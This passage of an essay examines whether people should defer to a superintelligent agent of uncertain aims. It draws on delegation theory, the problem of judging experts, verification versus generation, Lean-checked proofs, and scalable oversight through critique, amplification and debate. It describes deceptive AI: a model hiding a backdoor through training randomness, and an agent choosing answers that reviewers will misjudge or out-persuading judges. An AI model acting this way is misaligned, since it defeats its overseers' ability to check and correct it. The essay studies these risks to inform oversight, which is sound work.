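So far the expert has used her own probabilities but your goals. Suppose instead that she wants the opposite of what you want. In the first world she takes the sure 0.5, and in the second she takes the bet and gets you nothing. Deferring to her then gives you 0.25 on average, half of what you would get by deciding for yourself. Her accuracy causes the loss, because an equally hostile adviser who knew no more than you would expect either option to give you 0.5 and so would have no preference between them.

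Most advisers fall between these cases, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to cover them. In one of its examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and expects to gain 2. Bob can first look into another box, which lets him rule out one of the three amounts. If he wanted what Alice wants, delegating to him would bring her 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which. Delegating to him then brings her only 1.92 on average, less than the 2 she expects alone, so she should decide for herself.

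Handing over every possible decision is provably rational only if you would come to share the agent's preferences once you learned what it believes and wants. This is close to perfect alignment, and nobody could show that a superintelligent agent meets it. Handing over a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain whenever rain is certain and a 40 percent chance whenever it is impossible. He is badly underconfident, but someone with no information of her own would never do worse, on average, by letting him handle her bets on rain.

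Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the options it has that you don't. If the worst of Bob's options is better for Alice than the best of her own, she should delegate to him even if he is trying to hurt her. A superintelligent agent would have enormous reach, which is a large part of its appeal. For example, it could cool a planet that the council can't cool alone. But it would also have far worse options than any human adviser, so the council can't assume that greater reach favours delegation.

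### Taking advice or handing over the decision

The council could keep the decision and ask the agent only for advice. To compare this with delegation, suppose the best weekly dose is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the agent knows this number. The council's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen dose and the best one. The agent wants a dose higher than the best one by a fixed amount $b$, its bias.

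If the council decides alone, it picks 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates, the agent always adds $b$ to the best dose, so the loss is $b^2$.

Advice is more complicated, because the council knows that the agent has a reason to exaggerate. If the council believed exact reports, an agent with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to each of them. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that in equilibrium the better-informed side in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, below 0.3 and above it, and the council responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When the best dose is exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. At any lower number it prefers 0.15 and at any higher number it prefers 0.65, so it has no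 reason to lie. The council's average loss is

$$\frac{0.3^3+0.7^3}{12}\approx 0.031$$

In 2002 the economist Wouter Dessein compared this kind of advice with delegation. The table shows the council's average loss under delegation and under the most informative advice possible.

| Agent's bias | Delegating | Taking advice | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
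| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the agent's bias is small, the council does better to let the agent choose the dose than to ask for advice and decide for itself, because it would lose more from vague reports than from doses that are slightly too high. At a bias of 0.25, the agent can no longer say anything credible, so its advice is useless. Above about 0.29, delegating is worse than deciding without advice.

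The council could also delegate within limits. If the agent's bias is 0.3 and the council forbids any dose above 0.7, the average loss is 0.054, well below the average loss if the council decided alone. The cap prevents the worst overdoses but still lets the agent use its knowledge when the best dose is low.

All of these results require the council to know how biased the agent is, which Herrmann and colleagues call unrealistic for AI systems. The assumption makes a large difference. Suppose the council thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the bias is 0.1 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.9, and nothing stops the agent from choosing doses above 1. Delegating then loses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 on average, so the council should decide alone. The model also assumes that the council interprets every message correctly, so advice never leaves it worse off than deciding alone. In practice,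 an agent that could predict how people respond to arguments might do real damage as an adviser.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The council therefore has to find out how accurate and how biased the agent is, without being able to check its reasoning. Laypeople have a similar problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could justifiably trust one expert more than a rival, and listed five kinds of evidence:

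- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes learn from how experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. This evidence is nearly useless for judging a superintelligent agent, because the agent would out-argue any human critic whether it was right or wrong. A debate between AI systems would be more evenly matched.

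Agreement is useful only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If $X$ is the first expert's belief in a hypothesis $H$ and $Y$ is the second's, the evidence from both together is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

If the second expert would agree with the first whether or not $H$ is true, the last fraction is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence for $H$. The same applies to a million copies of the agent. Oceanographers who endorsed the plan only because the agent's report persuaded them would add very little evidence, but an oceanographer who ran her own experiment would add some, because the experiment could have produced evidence against the plan.

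Third parties can certify a surgeon because other surgeons understand surgery, but nobody has that kind of understanding of an agent that outperforms all of society. Its developers could describe how they trained it, and examiners could certify that it solves problems with known answers. Both would be good evidence of the agent's competence, but the council has little doubt about that.

Evidence about interests can help the council judge how far to trust a claim. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The council could ask what the agent's developer would gain from approval, and discount the developer's assurances accordingly. It can't look up the agent's own aims, because even the developer may not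 know them.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. Novices can check some of an expert's answers without sharing the expertise, because a question that is too hard for them at one time can be easy later. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who keeps getting such questions right, out of many possible answers, is very unlikely to be guessing.

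A track record can justify trusting a superintelligent agent just as well, within limits. The council could score thousands of the agent's forecasts about harvests, storms and chemical reactions as they came due. If the record was good, the council could trust the agent as people trust a chess program, which they expect to win even though they can't predict its moves. But the record would mainly be evidence of the agent's knowledge rather than of its goals, since even an agent with a bias of 0.3 knows the best dose exactly.

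### Whether novices can use this evidence

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't use Goldman's criteria as he intended, even with human experts, because using them properly takes expertise that novices lack. A well-prepared debater can look better than a genuine expert. To judge whether scientists agree for good reasons, a novice would have to know how much those scientists ought to rely on each other, which differs between fields. Scientists on both sides of a dispute have money and prestige at stake, and it takes expertise to see whose judgement these have distorted.

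Track records have the same problem when people dispute what counts as success. If new brake pads work well, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Levy points out that experts still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected mortality, which is one of the easiest outcomes to measure. One study linked it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions. After eleven years of engineered weather, the council could confirm that the planet had cooled and still not know whether a different plan would have left people better off.

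Levy accepts that people often learn from experts by using the criteria, but he thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities, for example, trusts people with university degrees. A person can apply the same criteria just as carefully and still be misled if they trust the wrong institutions.

This argument is strong for disputes that have lasted for years, such as the one over climate change, where each side has its own professors and its own version of the record. It applies less well to an easily checked record that nobody has yet examined. Levy replies that if a record settled the matter, people would already have used it, but they can't have done so with a new agent whose forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived. His point about extending trust is harder to answer. The council trusts its own thermometers and fisheries inspectors,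 and can extend that trust to a forecast they confirm. It has no comparable starting point for trusting the agent's aims.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if the council has established that the agent is reliable, it still has to decide what to do with its own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's preemption view holds that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) formulates a version for AI and gives the main argument for it, that anyone who mixes a better judgement with a worse one will probably be right less often than someone who relies on the better one alone.

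Suppose the agent answers 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the council 60 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the agent is right 93 percent of the time. An ideal reasoner who weighed both opinions would side with the agent every time, with only slightly less confidence when the council disagreed. If the council overruled the agent in a random tenth of their disagreements, its accuracy would fall from 95 to 91.5 percent. With a gap this large, the preemption view and careful weighing lead to the same decisions, and the preemption view is simpler.

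The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons can't reject an authority's statement when it is obviously absurd, and they should be able to. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip finds this objection more convincing for a single expert than for a broad consensus, since scientific truths can be very counterintuitive. A superintelligent agent is a single expert, but its correct statements would often sound absurd. The council should therefore treat absurdity as a reason to investigate a statement, but only a weak reason to reject it.

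Lange raises three further objections that he considers worse for AI than for people. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. A system that shapes what people read can make it hard for them to notice that it has misled them. And if it gives no reasons, those who drop their own reasons are left with none. He prefers the total evidence view, on which the system's output is one reason among others, though a weighty one. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four situations:

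1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A superintelligent agent would seldom trigger the last two, because it has no human equals and would have considered nearly everything people know. The second depends on people noticing the errors. The first applies to the cooling plan immediately, since nobody has validated the agent on an eleven-year alteration of an ocean, and it would apply to almost anything else new. If the council followed Lange's rule strictly, it would defer to the agent on familiar questions but hesitate on new ones, where the agent's help would be most valuable. That seems about right if the agent's aims are uncertain, but if its aims were good,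 people would miss out on a great deal of benefit.

The argument for preemption also assumes that the agent's errors are honest, which a good record on ordinary questions can't establish. The council should still give no weight to its own opinion of the ocean chemistry. Worsnip argues that people who are outright incompetent to assess some evidence only make things worse by trying. But the council should consider the other relevant evidence it has, such as how the developers trained the agent and who gains from the plan.

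Worsnip also distinguishes deference about facts from deference about values. An epidemiologist knows how a virus spreads, but has no special authority on how to balance the risk of infection against a child's schooling. The council could accept the agent's forecast of fish stocks and decide for itself whether the fishing communities should bear the loss. This division is sensible, though Bostrom would extend his principle to questions of value too.

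The principle of epistemic heed requires people to reason for themselves as far as possible while paying careful attention to a superintelligence's opinion. Its defenders argue that people would lose something by deferring completely, even to a perfectly capable and well-meaning superintelligence. They follow Aristotle in holding that judgement is part of a good human life and needs practice. A critic can reply that human reasoning doesn't make a correct decision any more correct. The defenders answer that people care about more than reaching the correct decision, just as people who walk when driving would be faster care about more than arriving quickly.

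The case for heeding advice is stronger when the superintelligence may not be perfect, because people who stop practising also lose the ability to notice mistakes. But heeding advice, on this account, includes understanding the reasons for it, and the council can't understand the reasons for the cooling plan. It could still write down its own judgement and reasons before it hears the agent's recommendation, so that the agent has no chance to persuade anyone first. The council would then have a record of where the two disagreed, even if it followed the agent every time.

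## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

If the council could check the cooling plan, it would have less need to trust the agent. Nobody on the council could have written the plan, but people often check things they couldn't have produced. Someone who has forgotten a lock's combination can tell at once whether a friend's guess opens the lock.

Many AI safety researchers rely on a general version of this observation, usually put as "verification is easier than generation". It means that deciding whether a given answer is acceptable takes less skill or effort than finding an acceptable answer. Whether this is true depends on which answers the evaluator has to check:

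- One given answer: she has a particular answer in front of her and must find out whether it is right.
- Any possible answer: she needs a method that gives the correct verdict on everything anyone could submit.
- Answers chosen to win approval: they come from an agent that wants her to accept them and may know where her method fails.

Most of the evidence that checking an answer is easier than producing it concerns single answers from honest sources, but the council may be dealing with an agent that wants its approval.

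### Timetables and other quick checks

A university has to fit five exams into three days so that no student has two on the same day. Some students take both biology and chemistry. Others take biology and maths, chemistry and maths, maths and physics, or physics and history. Someone proposes biology and physics on Monday, chemistry and history on Tuesday, and maths on Wednesday. A clerk checks this by confirming that none of the five pairs shares a day.

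There are $3^5=243$ possible timetables, so she could also find one by trial and error. With 40 exams there are $3^{40}$, or about 12 billion billion, and a computer that tried a billion a second could need 385 years. The clerk would still have at most 780 pairs to check. Cleverer methods are much faster than trying every timetable, but the time needed by every known method that always works grows exponentially with the number of exams.

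Computer scientists put this problem in a class called NP. A problem belongs to NP if it has a fast checking procedure $V$ such that

$$x\text{ has a solution}\iff V(x,y)=1\text{ for some short }y$$

Here $x$ is the list of exams and clashes, $y$ is a timetable, and $V$ is the clerk's check. "Fast" and "short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of $x$. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve fast. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP (Leike, 2022, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*), though nobody has proved it. If they are right, large timetables are much harder to find than to check.

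In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a formula that he had found with the company's model Fable. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* explains that the formula disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that a certain type of function can always be reversed. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for almost 90 years, but one counterexample is enough to refute it, and anyone with patience or a computer can check the algebra.

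Even for problems in NP, a quick check may not cover everything people want to know. A clerk can confirm that a school timetable has no clashes, but to confirm that no other timetable gives students more rest, she would have to rule out all the others. There may also be no short proof that a timetable without clashes is impossible. A checker who can question a more powerful prover can do better with such claims, which is part of the idea behind debate between AI systems. Without such help, a council might confirm that an agent's cooling plan is better than doing nothing, but not that the agent has no better plan.

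### Programs that may never halt

It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would loop forever if the answer were "halts" and stop if it were "never halts", so the procedure would be wrong about this program either way.

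Some very short programs are also hard to judge in practice. Consider one that goes through the whole numbers in order and stops at the first $n$ that breaks this inequality:

$$\sigma(n)\le H_n+e^{H_n}\ln H_n$$

Here $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$, and $H_n$ is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the inequality holds for every $n$ if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A student could write the program in ten lines, but until November 2026 nobody knew whether it would ever halt. The hypothesis has now been proved, so the program will never halt.

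Turing's result rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but an evaluator seldom needs one. She can accept only programs that obviously halt, such as those in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times. This rejects many programs that would halt, but never accepts one that wouldn't. The form of an answer matters because, as a commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) explains, authors can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever they send her. She can regain that advantage by requiring the author to keep the answer simple.

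The council could apply the same rule and reject any plan that the agent can't make easy to check. It would then have to turn down the cooling plan and accept another decade of warming, even if the plan was good.

Mathematical proofs are unusual because a computer can check any proof in a formal language, whoever wrote it. Finding a proof is harder. *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains that in any sufficiently rich theory, no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

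### Answers chosen to win approval

Leike defends the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, but he also lists exceptions. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is yours. It is also easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog, and cryptography depends on tasks like these.

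Checking is even harder when the author is hostile, because he can search for answers on which the checker fails. Programs that play Go better than any human have lost to simple tricks that exploit their weaknesses. Leike imagines a malicious AI that writes the code for training another model and hides a back door in that model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong. Reviewers normally run code to see what it does, but that is unsafe if the code might attack the computer. Leike thinks that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

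In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some contrived AI models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter outside the model can distinguish from safe ones. They conclude that a system's judgement cannot be separated from its intelligence.

Another of Wentworth's commenters argues that a good reviewer who can't follow an answer rejects it or asks for a simpler version, so the dangerous answers are the ones she wrongly believes she has understood. The commenter expects such answers to be rare. They probably are rare in work from colleagues, whose mistakes are more or less random, but not in work from an agent that submits whichever draft its reviewers will misjudge.

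### Research, products and plans

Outside mathematics, nobody can prove that checking an answer is easier than producing it, so the argument relies on experience, and Leike gives some familiar examples. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in. People compare smartphones they couldn't build. Firms assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working, and if these assessments were useless, firms that skipped them would have a competitive advantage.

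His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to produce, and its four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77 percent of them.

The committees' agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on $0.25^2+0.75^2$, or about 62 percent, of them. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, since both may have admired the same flawed method. Still, the reviewers clearly did better than chance with roughly an eightieth of the authors' effort.

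Leike wants people to evaluate alignment research that AI systems produce. He argues that if such research weren't easier to evaluate than to produce, a human who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI company would have to solve it again for itself. This is a good argument about human-level research, but it assumes that the author isn't trying to mislead readers.

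Christiano similarly argued in 2022 that checking is far easier than producing in practically every field of research and development. He was answering Yudkowsky, who had argued that if an AI's output was powerful enough to save the world, people couldn't safely check it before acting on it. Yudkowsky reasoned that a more capable AI considers options that people don't, and that people can't foresee all the consequences of its proposals.

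John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doesn't accept the claim even for household goods. He expects that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, flip-flops or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows cool air into the room and pumps hot air out of the window, causing warm outdoor air to leak in. The buyer feels the cool air and doesn't notice the leak. Leike concedes something similar about nutritional supplements, which often don't contain what the label promises and which buyers can't test without a laboratory.

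A commenter replies that almost anything could be improved with enough research, but a buyer only needs a product that leaves her better off. He says that when he looks into popular products, he mostly finds clever features he hadn't noticed. This seems right about refrigerators, since a mediocre one is still much better than none and its maker gains nothing from poisoning the customer. But the reply depends on hidden flaws being small, which the council can't assume about an ocean or an agent with unknown aims.

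Another example in the discussion is choosing the best refrigerator for someone by her own long-term values. She can't write down a test for this, and even if an AI gave her a formal proof that one model was best, she couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what she values. One commenter points out that this isn't a computational problem, because nobody can describe a computation, however slow, that would pick her refrigerator. Even for a hard computational problem, such as counting all the timetables without clashes, anyone can describe a slow method. So when people can't state what they want, the theory of NP doesn't support the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

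### What people can evaluate

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The last column applies his categories to the cooling plan.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Examples | Part of the cooling plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a number go up | A precise score | Predicting internet text | Making the compound more cheaply |
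| Normal science | Experiments and formal methods, such as mathematics | Physics, biology | Whether the compound is stable in seawater |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, futurism, some political debates | Whether a cooler planet justifies the loss to fishing communities |

Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of evaluating normal science and a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, where disagreements last much longer. A field is harder to judge when its researchers can run fewer experiments. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled trials and have to work with whatever data exist.

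The plan's forecast of temperature and rainfall doesn't fit neatly into the table. Its subject is normal science, but the only complete experiment would be to carry out the plan. Before the vote, the council can test parts of the forecast in tanks and climate models, but it has to judge the rest by thinking and arguing.

People can also judge the process behind the work, as a patient assesses a doctor. They can study how AI systems behave where people can check their work, and examine the systems' internal workings. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that these methods together will let people use AI for alignment research, but he means systems about as capable as the best human experts, and he first considers ones that aren't scheming. People can't safely assume either condition for a superintelligent agent.

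### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet.

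A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so it doesn't need insight into why the proof works. Kernels can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages because two versions are unlikely to share the same bug. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. They had no reason to suspect Alpöge, but precautions like these would also protect them against an author who was trying to cheat.

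Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes two shorter versions that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released on 25 November. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, and the other has about 76,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that a powerful cloud machine needed 21 hours to compile the original, while an ordinary computer can compile the shortest version in one to two hours. No mathematician had read that version through either. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they knew why, but explanations followed quickly. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an account by Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, that sets out the central argument in 15 steps, along with two written-out versions of more than 1,000 pages each.

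They still had to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes what its author wrote down. In ordinary notation the statement is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\ s\neq 1,\ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

for every complex number $s$, where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function. Each condition needs attention. The zeta function has no value at 1, for example, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the statement leaves that point out. A reader also has to check the definition of $\zeta$ itself. If someone had defined it to equal 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros, the statement would be true for a trivial reason, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

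In this case, mathematicians had settled how to state the Riemann hypothesis formally before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe building the definitions for Mathlib and stating the hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's definition exactly. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it relied on no extra assumptions.

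When no such wording exists, people have to check that the formal statements match what they meant to prove. Topaz, Litt and Poiroux (2025) discussed an earlier AI formalisation in which Poiroux's team had checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Checking the statements is much less work than reading the proofs, but no program can do it, because only people know what they meant.

Even in mathematics, checking an answer loses much of its advantage over producing one when proofs aren't formal. AI has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that mathematicians now have thousands of pages of AI-written proofs to check.

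### Why nobody can state the benefit formally

To check the cooling plan in the same way, someone would have to write "this plan benefits humanity" as a formal statement. In the notation used earlier, that statement is $B(a,b)>0$, where $a$ is the plan and $b$ is the baseline. The hard part is defining the terms.

A proof that the plan is good would have to represent the resulting world as a mathematical model of the ocean, the atmosphere and several billion people. A proof about the zeta function needs no measurements, because the function is itself a mathematical object, but a proof about the plan would be only as reliable as the model. If the model left out a species of plankton, a flawless proof would show only that the plan was good for an ocean without that species. The council would also have to choose a baseline to compare the resulting world against, and that choice can determine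 whether the same plan counts as a gain or a loss.

The measure $V$ of how good a world is for people would be harder still. Mathematicians could compare the Lean statement with a hypothesis whose meaning they had agreed on for more than a century, but people don't agree on what makes a life go well or how to add up gains and losses across lives. If the agent offered its own definition of $V$, the council would have to judge it by thinking and arguing. An agent that wanted approval could choose a definition with a flaw far harder to notice than a zeta function that always equals 1.

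Narrower statements are more promising. The council could ask for a proof that the ships' control software never orders a dose above a fixed limit and always stops the release within an hour of a command. Its members could understand such a statement. But as a commenter on Wentworth's post points out, formally specifying what a program should do can be at least as much work as writing it. The proof would also cover only the software, so engineers would have to test the valves and sensors separately.

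AI systems are likely to become very good at meeting requirements that can be tested. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". But the agent could prove that its plan met every limit the council wrote down and still harm something the limits left out.

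## Helping a weaker judge: debate, decomposition and critique

A council that can't check a plan alone can ask other AI systems to help. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker evaluator supervise a stronger system, usually with this kind of help. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the need for it with the example of an AI that writes a long public policy report for people who don't understand its science.

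Suppose an AI system sends a health minister a report recommending that her country vaccinate schoolchildren against flu before elderly people, who now come first, on a timetable that differs between its 1,024 districts. The system forecasts 40,000 fewer hospital admissions over five years. Its argument fills 6,000 pages and depends on an epidemic model that nobody in her ministry can follow. Researchers designed most scalable oversight methods for training, in which people judge many answers and developers adjust the system to earn better verdicts. The minister could also use these methods to judge a single plan.

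### Critics and assistants

The simplest method is critique, in which a second model looks for flaws in the plan. It might write that the main vaccine trial left out children with asthma, and give the page number. The minister then only has to confirm the omission, which is much easier than finding it. Developers can train the critic by rewarding it for flaws that people confirm. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier research in which such critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

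A criticism can also mislead. For example, a second trial, reported 3,000 pages later, might have included children with asthma. A critic that is rewarded for convincing people has no reason to mention this, so the minister also needs someone to challenge the critic's claims.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, starts by dividing the question:

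1. The minister splits "Will this plan reduce admissions?" into smaller questions, such as how well the vaccine works in children and whether clinics can give the doses on time.
2. Copies of an existing model answer the smaller questions, and she combines their answers into a verdict.
3. Developers train a new model to give directly the verdicts that she and the copies reach together.
4. She starts again with copies of the new model, each of which can now handle a question that used to need the whole team.

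If every question splits into five, the model after six rounds of amplification gives answers that would have taken $5^6=15{,}625$ copies of the original model. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates amplification to factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into manageable subtasks. Both depend on finding a good way to split the question. Amplification also has to keep errors from building up, because each new model learns from the previous model's verdicts.

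In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train assistants to help them evaluate. The minister might first train one model to check statistics and another to summarise medical trials, using feedback as in RLHF on tasks where she can judge the results. With their help, she rates draft vaccination plans, and her ratings are used to train a model that writes plans. That model can then help her evaluate something harder, such as a reform of the whole health service. Amplification trains a model to imitate the assisted minister's verdicts, whereas recursive reward modelling trains a model to earn high ratings from her. A model trained to earn high ratings can find plans that she and her assistants would never have thought of, but it can also find plans that they overrate.

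### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. A debate has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
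5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to win.

One debater, Alice, defends the vaccination plan, which starts from a total of 180,000 flu admissions last winter. The other, Bob, says this total is too high. Alice has to give separate totals for the northern and southern districts, and Bob has to say which of the two is wrong. They keep halving the disputed area until, after ten rounds, they disagree about a single district. The minister then checks that district's hospital records to see who is right. If Alice's original total was correct, she can give correct totals for both halves in every round, so Bob has no error to point to.

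The debate follows only one of the lines of argument that bear on the plan. This is enough if both debaters are strong, because each will steer towards the opponent's weakest point. Bob therefore wins if he refutes any one of Alice's claims. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find this rule unnatural and will still side with Alice because of a moving point that Bob didn't address. When an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, debaters must also state how confident they are in each piece. Bob can then attack a weak piece only if Alice overstated her confidence in it.

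A debater, Alice, can also argue that nobody can settle the question within the limit, and she wins unless her opponent, Bob, can settle it. Without this rule, a debate about a question too hard to settle would still produce a confident winner.

### What a debate can decide

To find out how much debate helps a judge, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, like the checking procedure for a problem in NP. Its input is the question $q$ and the debaters' statements. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the formulas below, $\exists x$ means that Alice can find a statement $x$, and $\forall y$ means that $x$ holds up against every reply $y$ from Bob.

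| Help for the judge | The judge accepts if | What she can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P |
| One statement from one prover | $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ | NP |
| One statement and one reply | $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ | One level above NP in the usual ranking |
| A long debate | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than NP. One example of a PSPACE problem is counting the primes below $2^{1000}$. No computer could go through all these numbers, but a debate about the total takes only about a thousand rounds. Alice gives a total for each half of the range, Bob says which total is false, and they repeat this on the half he picks until one number is left. The judge checks that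 Alice's totals add up and tests whether that number is prime.

A judge with a single prover can decide more questions than the table shows if it may ask the prover many random questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such a judge can also decide everything in PSPACE. But his method turns the question into algebra, which doesn't work when some steps are a person's judgements.

The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems, the number of places she must check in the transcript grows with the logarithm of the question's length. Making the question a thousand times longer adds only a fixed number of places. But the theorem assumes ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer their complexity results as analogies, and don't expect trained systems to reach all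 of PSPACE.

### What has to be true of the debaters and the judge

The most important assumption behind debate is that honesty is the winning strategy. "AI Safety via Debate" claims that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and says that only experiments can show where this holds. If it holds, a debater trained to win will learn to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, but otherwise it will learn to lie well.

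The claim clearly holds for the admissions total, because if the total is false, at least one part of it must be false. It is less clear that the claim holds when a statement succeeds by persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. This doesn't refute the claim, since both sides of a debate would be equally skilled, but that skill needn't favour the side that is right. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to how much information the AI systems gave and how fast they gave it. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI restricted to human speed and message length, so a strict limit on the length of statements would probably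 help the minister.

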